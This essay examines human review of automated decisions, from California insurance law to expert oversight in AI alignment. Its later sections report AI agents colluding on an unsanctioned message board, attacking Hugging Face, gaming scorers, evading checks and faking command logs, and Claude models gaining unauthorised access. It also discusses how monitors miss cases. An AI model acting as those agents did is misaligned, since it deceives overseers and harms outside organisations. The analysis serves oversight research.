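### California's rule for refusing care

California's SB 1120, in effect since 1 January 2025, regulates how health insurers decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* notes that the law covers reviews before, during and after treatment. Under the statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another competent health professional must make that decision, after considering the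 recommendation of the patient's own provider and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

The insurer must explain a refusal in writing, including the clinical reasons, and tell the patient how to file a grievance. It must also give her doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

The law concentrates this effort on refusals. Ordinary staff may approve a request, and the ban on AI decisions doesn't mention approvals. If an insurer refuses one request in ten, its professionals can spend ten times as long on each refusal as they could on each request if they had to read them all. Wrong approvals can also hurt patients by exposing them to unnecessary treatment, but a refusal overrides a doctor who has already recommended the care.

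Before the law existed, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed denials after 1.2 seconds, which is hardly enough time to consider a patient's history. But the law sets no minimum review time and no test of whether reviewers notice mistakes. An insurer could supply a name, a telephone number and a well-written explanation without anyone having thought about the case.

### A human check on a bad system

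Green thinks rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, policies and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require, and that the promise of a human check makes officials and the public comfortable with systems they should have rejected.

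Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias in the score, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries remain.

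The reply overlooks that a score could prompt a judge to look again at the evidence without settling the outcome. But Green also cites experiments in which risk scores led judges and others to give more weight to risk, and research in which people did not realise how much a machine's advice had influenced them. If that happens in court, anyone who believes that judges should decide sentences has a reason to keep the score from them, even if a judge still signs the sentence.

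Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, and the city's police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose two officers check 100 such matches, and each independently rejects 60% of the wrong ones. About 15 wrong matches would pass both checks, compared with at most four right ones, so even two careful officers couldn't make the system fit for deciding whom to arrest.

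Some of the evidence Green cites counts against his argument. In an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His argument is also weaker against someone who accepts that human judges make more mistakes and still wants them to decide. To answer that person, he has to show that the judge isn't really deciding, which is harder to measure than the share of errors a reviewer catches.

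### The person who takes the blame

After the Detroit arrest, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed them, saying that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although his department had chosen to use it. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, they protect the system and its designers.

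Elish's historical case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of a critical water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error.

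The operators did make serious mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it, but she objects to blaming them for conditions that others controlled. The professional whose name and phone number appear on a Californian denial letter could be blamed in the same way. If the insurer gave her 50 cases an hour, anyone who called that number would reach the person with the least power to change how the insurer works.

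A signature may move responsibility from the managers who set the workload to an employee who couldn't refuse it. This undermines the simplest argument from accountability, which is that a signature ensures someone is responsible.

### Proof, liability and the power to refuse

Green proposes that an agency justify a system before using it. The agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the proposed human oversight works, and then win public approval. Manheim and Homewood similarly ask for a substantive argument that a system with a human in the loop achieves effective control.

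A police force could meet a regulator's demand for precise proof by testing officers on thousands of known faces. The clinic has only six wrong plans a year, so it would have to rely mainly on planted errors and evidence from other hospitals. A regulator that insisted on precision would rule out the rare, high-stakes uses in which case-by-case review is most attractive. It could reasonably accept rougher evidence if the clinic kept to a low cap on volume and also compared the reviewed AI plans with those its specialists write alone.

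Another reply is to hold the deployer liable, so that the organisation that chose the system and set the workload pays for the harm. SB 1120 partly does this, because the state's penalties fall on the insurer. But a deployer could still escape part of its liability by arguing that the clinician should have overruled the AI.

California's legislature tried to limit that defence with AB 2575, which would also have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions of clinical standards, and didn't discuss the liability provision. He signed another bill, AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment.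 California clinicians therefore have a clearer right to disagree with an AI, but not the extra protection from retaliation that AB 2575 would have given them.

It is fair to blame a reviewer for an error only if she had time and the power to refuse. She also needs other people. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on a professional's relationships with colleagues, developers and the people her decisions affect. An organisation can weaken her judgment without overruling it, because confident AI output may discourage her from asking a colleague for advice.

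### Every decision, or only those that people contest?

A right of appeal may seem enough if the aim is to give people reasons and someone to answer them. Most people who receive a correct decision won't ask for a review, so staff can focus on those who do. An appeal can also be a better check than routine review, because the person affected points to the suspected fault and may bring new evidence, as an opposing lawyer does.

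Many people never appeal a decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefits agency's software refuses 10,000 claims a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. One in five of the wrongly refused applicants appeals, and so does one in twenty of the others, so the agency hears 650 appeals. Even if it decides every one correctly, it helps 200 people and leaves 800 without money they are owed.

If staff instead read all 10,000 refusals before sending them and caught 40% of the errors, they would help 400 people, twice as many as appeals do. They would have to read 25 files for each error they caught, while appeals reviewers read about three. If staff caught only 10% of the errors, they would help 100 people, fewer than appeals do. In general, appeals correct more errors than routine review when the share of wronged people who appeal, multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed, is greater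 than the routine reviewer's catch rate.

Green adds that an appeal puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, who may lack the knowledge or money to pursue it. The agency can reduce that burden by explaining the decision clearly, providing a simple form, and continuing to pay an existing benefit until it has heard the appeal. It can also learn from the results. The ICO advises organisations to look for faults in a system whose decisions reviewers often reverse. But a low number of appeals is weak evidence that the system is working, and people seldom appeal against a mistake in their favour.

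For a refused loan or a parking fine, then, accountability by itself supports a good right of appeal rather than human review of every decision. The person affected knows about the decision, can usually wait for an answer and can recover most of what she lost. The case for involving a person in every decision is stronger when any of these conditions fails. Someone the police arrest because of a false match can't get back the night in a cell, and a patient whose insurer refuses urgent surgery can't wait a month for a reply.

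If some decisions belong to people, as some believe, a person has to make them even when review catches few errors. For example, if only a judge may send someone to prison, a judge has to decide every case, including those that no defendant would appeal. She also has to weigh the evidence herself rather than sign off on a score, however accurate the score is.

A right of appeal would protect hardly any patients at the clinic. Unlike an insurer's refusal to cover treatment, a mistake in where software has drawn the edge of a tumour isn't visible to the patient, and by the time she finds out, the radiation has done its damage. She can still ask before treatment starts why the specialist chose this plan over another, but the specialist can answer honestly only after personally examining her plan.

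## Does alignment research undervalue methods that work only at small volume?

The clinic's specialist reads every treatment plan because a single wrong one can do irreversible harm. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the early papers on iterated amplification and debate, has proposed that alignment researchers start from the opposite case. In his low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it.

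Christiano turns this into a mathematical goal. He compares the AI system with an aligned one, which does what its overseers would want. Over a long run of decisions, the system's total shortfall should be no more than about

ρk√T

T is the number of decisions. ρ is the most a single decision can matter, measured as the largest gap in expected value between two outputs the system could give at one step, assuming it behaves well from then on. k is the delay in learning, counted in decisions. When the system makes a decision, its developers have had time to train it on everything up to k decisions earlier. The formula leaves out a constant factor.

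The goal is useful because the permitted total loss grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. If the number of decisions quadruples, that total doubles, so the permitted loss per decision halves. With enough decisions, the loss permitted on each becomes arbitrarily small, as long as ρ and k don't grow.

In this setting, sampling and retraining are enough, provided people can score the outputs well. They score decisions the system has actually made and retrain it on the scores, so nobody has to foresee the difficult cases. When the world changes, the system does badly for a while and then adapts, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm because each one is small. People don't need to score every decision, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average score, although the system learns more slowly from fewer scores.

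Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for problems with a bowl-shaped error surface, where a learner that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom. Neural networks don't meet that condition, and Christiano's argument for them is heuristic. He argues that if training fails to find the best possible network, this should limit the aligned system as well as the one he compares it with.

### What an average leaves out

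The bound protects people only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose the missing constant is 1 and, generously, that the system learns from each decision before making the next, so k is 1. The messaging service sends two million messages a year, and a wrong one costs $50. The bound then allows a loss of about $71,000 a year, or 3.5 cents a message, compared with $1 a message if nobody checks them. For the clinic, with 300 plans a year and $200,000 of harm from each wrong one, the same formula allows about $3.5 million a year. Releasing every AI plan unread would do only $1.2 million of harm, so the bound doesn't protect the clinic's patients.

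Slow feedback weakens the bound further. If feedback to the service's system always lagged 1,000 messages behind, the service would have to send 2.5 billion messages before the bound fell to $1 per message. If the clinic's errors take two years to discover, k is about 600 and the bound exceeds $2 billion. A real system may do far better than this worst-case limit, but the clinic would have no guarantee of that.

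Whether a decision is low-stakes also depends on whose losses one counts. For a hospital network with a million cancer patients, one wrong plan is a tiny share of the total, and with k at 1 the bound comes to $200 a patient. But the patient who gets the wrong plan still suffers $200,000 of harm. The network could achieve an excellent average through retraining even if every remaining mistake did irreversible harm to a patient.

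Christiano splits alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the handling of catastrophes. In the low-stakes problem, he assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. He starts with this half because he can define it precisely and doesn't yet know how to define the other. A precise definition lets researchers tell more easily whether a proposed solution works, and anyone who gets stuck on the low-stakes problem would have got stuck on the full problem too. He also expects both halves to need much the same thing, a good specification of what the system should do.

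That is a reasonable argument about the order of research. It doesn't imply that irreversible mistakes matter less or that low-stakes decisions are harmless. Christiano warns that a society could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

### Has the field neglected small-volume methods?

One reason to suspect neglect is that researchers defined their problem as how to supervise AI with limited human effort. A method that requires more human effort with every output can't solve that problem, however well it protects patients, so a researcher working on scalable oversight would have little reason to study how such a method works in a clinic. Still, the definition is weak evidence that researchers undervalue these methods, because people can work on one problem without thinking others are unimportant.

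Another reason is that the alternative, scalable oversight, lacks visible results. Ten years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", there is no public record of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, and Bodkin and colleagues knew of no research on scaling human oversight itself to the volume of code and experiments that AI now produces. But companies publish little about how they train their models, so they could be using one without disclosing it. And even if debate has proved hard to put into practice, expert review isn't necessarily better, and the experiments on reviewers give plenty of reason to doubt it too.

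Most of those experiments came from medicine, psychology and education, which is a hint that alignment researchers have neglected the subject. They have mostly studied people as judges of debates or readers of AI-written critiques, and seldom as the last check before an output takes effect. This may be a sensible division of labour, since hospitals are better places than AI companies to study doctors.

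The claim that alignment research undervalues these methods is therefore still an inference. There seem to be no good data on how alignment researchers divide their time and money between methods that scale and methods that don't. Even if the methods that don't scale received only a small share, one would still have to show that another study of expert review would do more good than another study of debate. Bodkin and colleagues don't make that claim. Their proposal, the comprehension audit, relies on close human examination but applies it only to a sample.

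### What people have found by looking closely

The best argument for small-volume methods is that much of what outsiders know about AI safety comes from a few people examining a few things carefully. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, has repeatedly reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the company's internal version of its August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training, and they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".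 Anthropic could have vetoed publication but required no redactions.

METR's reviews of a different section, on AI that automates research, followed a similar pattern. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had extensive access to unpublished data when it reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

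*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do that, and offered test results suggesting that Gemini lacked either this stealth or enough awareness of its situation.

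The reviewers quickly found cases of severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change that nobody had hidden got through the ordinary controls.

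A program that only rescored DeepMind's tests would not have tested this premise. An AI reviewer might have found the same counterexamples, but nobody ran that comparison. The reviewers also criticised an argument about a model, whereas the clinic holds back a model's outputs until someone has checked them. So the reviews support careful human study in general more than they support case-by-case review.

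An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is closer to the clinic's arrangement because in one case a person stood between an AI output and its effect. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. The institute's incident report describes a case where a human reviewer stopped an agent's unsanctioned change. This one success shows that such a check can work, but not how often it does.

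### An investigation too large to do by hand

METR's best-known investigation is weaker evidence for work done by hand than its small team suggests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. The agents worked hard to evade a check on their methods that OpenAI had never switched on.

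The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average transcript contained 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to finish it. At that rate, three people working ten hours a day for six days would have finished fewer than two transcripts. So the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

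Those agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. In one case, an OpenAI agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. In another, an automated search for agents that had faked the record of their own commands found 96 but missed others, including the agent that had started the message board. The human researchers also made mistakes. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, when it was an agent's name.

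Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team had checked the most important claims by hand, and that it learned of the faked commands only on the last visit. He concluded that nobody has good methods for overseeing large groups of AI agents, and that the difficulty is growing faster than the help AI provides. A Semafor columnist similarly wrote that the hope of countering rogue AI with other AI was tested in the real world and "came up short".

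This doesn't mean the investigators should have relied less on AI. Without it, they would have had two transcripts and no picture of how the agents worked together. Human checking improved the AI's analysis at a few important points, a much smaller role than the clinic gives its specialist.

### Training, difficulty and volume

The need for scale is clearest in training, because a developer that teaches a model from human judgments needs a great many of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports 133 million exchanges over eleven months, or about 400,000 a day. Some of these may not have produced training data, but no group of specialists could spend 40 minutes on each.

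This argument is decisive for training, but it has no bearing on whether the clinic's specialist should read 300 finished plans. Someone who judged every form of oversight by whether it could train a model would dismiss her review, even though it was never meant for training. If the field does undervalue small-volume methods, this confusion may be one cause. The same episode also shows that automated safeguards can fail undetected. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed earlier that the filters were off.

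A harder objection, which applies to both training and deployment, is that experts can't judge some outputs, however few there are.

Greenblatt notes that his team had advantages later investigators may lack. The agents communicated and reasoned in ordinary language and weren't generally much more capable than people. The team also had no strong reason to suspect its AI analysts of sabotage. Without those advantages, even a reader with unlimited time might not understand what had happened.

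In a narrow deployment, an operator can refuse to use outputs that nobody can judge. That keeps the review meaningful, but the operator will give up more benefit as AI improves. A clinic might one day turn down a plan that would have saved a patient because no specialist could see why it was better. Debate or some other form of scalable oversight could then help patients where more expert time could not. Research on those methods is therefore worthwhile even for someone who cares only about small clinics.

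The argument from volume mostly concerns how AI companies use AI internally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. They also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code.

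Nobody could review all that code as carefully as the clinic reviews its plans, but a company can still have people read some of it. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital losses each came from a single change to a system where mistakes spread immediately. An AI company could require a person to examine every change to its access controls or to the training of its next model, and let software review most other code.

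The company would need a rule for picking out those changes, and the rule would miss some. The reviewer would also have to notice the fault, and might not, since both of those firms already had ordinary controls in place. Still, the volume of changes at AI companies is a good argument only against reviewing every change, not against reviewing the few most dangerous ones.

### Delay and the gravest risks

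A company that waits for human approval may fall behind one that doesn't. This problem arises mainly in deployment, including when a company uses AI for its own research.

This objection is a prediction about what companies will do, and it doesn't make expert review any less effective where companies use it. But researchers have reason to care about adoption, because a method protects people only if someone uses it. The objection is stronger in some industries than in others. When a regulator requires a doctor to approve every prescription, all competitors face the same delay, but no comparable rule slows all the leading AI companies equally. A study of how to make expert review work is therefore more likely to change practice in a hospital than in an AI laboratory.

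The most serious objection is that alignment research may be meant for different risks. Many people in the field worry less about a bad treatment plan than about capable agents that can act almost anywhere. Greenblatt, for example, expects future incidents to involve teams of agents running entire companies. A researcher with that worry may think expert review is excellent for cancer clinics and still spend no time on it, because hospitals and medical researchers have strong reasons to study it without her, while few people outside the field will work on rogue agents. Her choice would look like neglect in a count of papers, even though she doesn't undervalue expert review.

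Case-by-case approval also works badly for such agents. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute, day and night. A person who had to approve each one would have been approving them without real review within an hour.

Even so, people make a small number of important decisions about general agents, such as whether a test network is really closed and which passwords the agents can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Someone who tested the connection before each set of runs might have prevented all four.

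The OpenAI case would have been harder to prevent this way. The agents passed messages through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. The service wasn't designed to keep users apart, and a reviewer would have had to foresee that agents would use it to talk to each other. These checks examine what people have set up, and only indirectly what the AI produces, but they are few and worth an expert's full attention.

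Only the argument from difficulty is a direct objection to expert review in a narrow, high-stakes use. The other four are reasons why alignment researchers would put most of their effort elsewhere, and together they make it hard to argue that the field neglects small-volume methods in general.

### Expert verdicts as a test for software

A middle position is that automated oversight depends on careful human review. Experts examine a limited number of cases, and developers use their verdicts as the trusted answers when testing their software.

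Twenty trusted answers were enough for Wijk and colleagues to check a method that they applied to more than a thousand transcripts. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so they devised a way to reconstruct it. OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the investigators compared these with their own estimates. This was easier to check because a time is a plain fact, while deciding whether an agent meant to deceive someone takes much more judgment.

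Anthropic's search for incidents shows why trusted cases are needed and why a few aren't enough. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while assembling files for METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, in which the model also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 4,500 working years to review them all, so only software could do it.

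The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. From four successes in four cases, Anthropic can be 95% confident only that the search catches more than about 47% of such incidents (0.05^(1/4), the exact lower bound when a checker has missed nothing). All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search catches other kinds of incidents. Testing the search on fifty varied cases that experts had confirmed by hand would have made the result far more convincing.

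To find out what a monitor misses, people also have to read transcripts that it did not flag. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company's automated monitoring sends about 50 transcripts a week to human reviewers. If the monitor chooses all of them, reviewers can learn how many of its alarms are false but almost nothing about what it overlooks.

Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million transcripts. Experts read 500 of those and find misconduct in 100, so about 2,000 of the flagged transcripts contain misconduct. They also read 1,000 unflagged transcripts and find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 3,000, could still contain misconduct. The monitor's catch rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

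If the experts read 10,000 unflagged transcripts and again found nothing, the upper limit on missed cases would fall to about 300, and the catch rate would be at least 87%. At ten minutes per transcript, this would take one person about a year of work, which an AI company can easily afford. The clinic can't do the equivalent, because it would need more than thirty years to produce 10,000 plans.

Developers can get trusted cases faster by creating them. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to subvert the company's own research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its usual oversight detects this. Chan and colleagues also suggest checking who or what had reviewed work that was later found to be defective. This second method uses real errors, but only after they have caused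 damage.

The trusted answers are only as good as the people who give them, and those people have to read the original transcripts, not AI summaries. Ten minutes is plausible for a short exchange but far too little for a transcript that takes 100 hours to read.

Close reading can also reveal new kinds of misconduct for the next test to cover. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log all incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. This would focus investigators' limited time on the incidents they are likely to learn the most from. Some incidents look minor until someone studies them, so investigators should also examine a few chosen at random from the log.

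The middle position treats expert review as valuable but temporary, since the experts' work prepares software to replace them. That makes sense where errors are common enough to test the replacement. With only six wrong plans a year, the clinic may never be able to test the software well enough to hand over the work, and its specialist may have to keep catching rare mistakes for decades. If alignment research undervalues anything here, it is probably the question of how to keep a permanent reviewer effective. This judgment is based on gaps in published work, since nobody has measured how much effort goes into the question.

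A useful study would not be expensive by the field's standards. Fifty specialists could each review 20 treatment plans, two of them faulty, with the full patient record and 40 minutes per plan. At the clinic's rates, their time would cost about $300,000, less than the computing credits METR's team used in six days. The study would measure the specialists' catch rate to within about ten percentage points. That rate would probably be higher than in the clinic's normal work, where fewer than one plan in ten is faulty.
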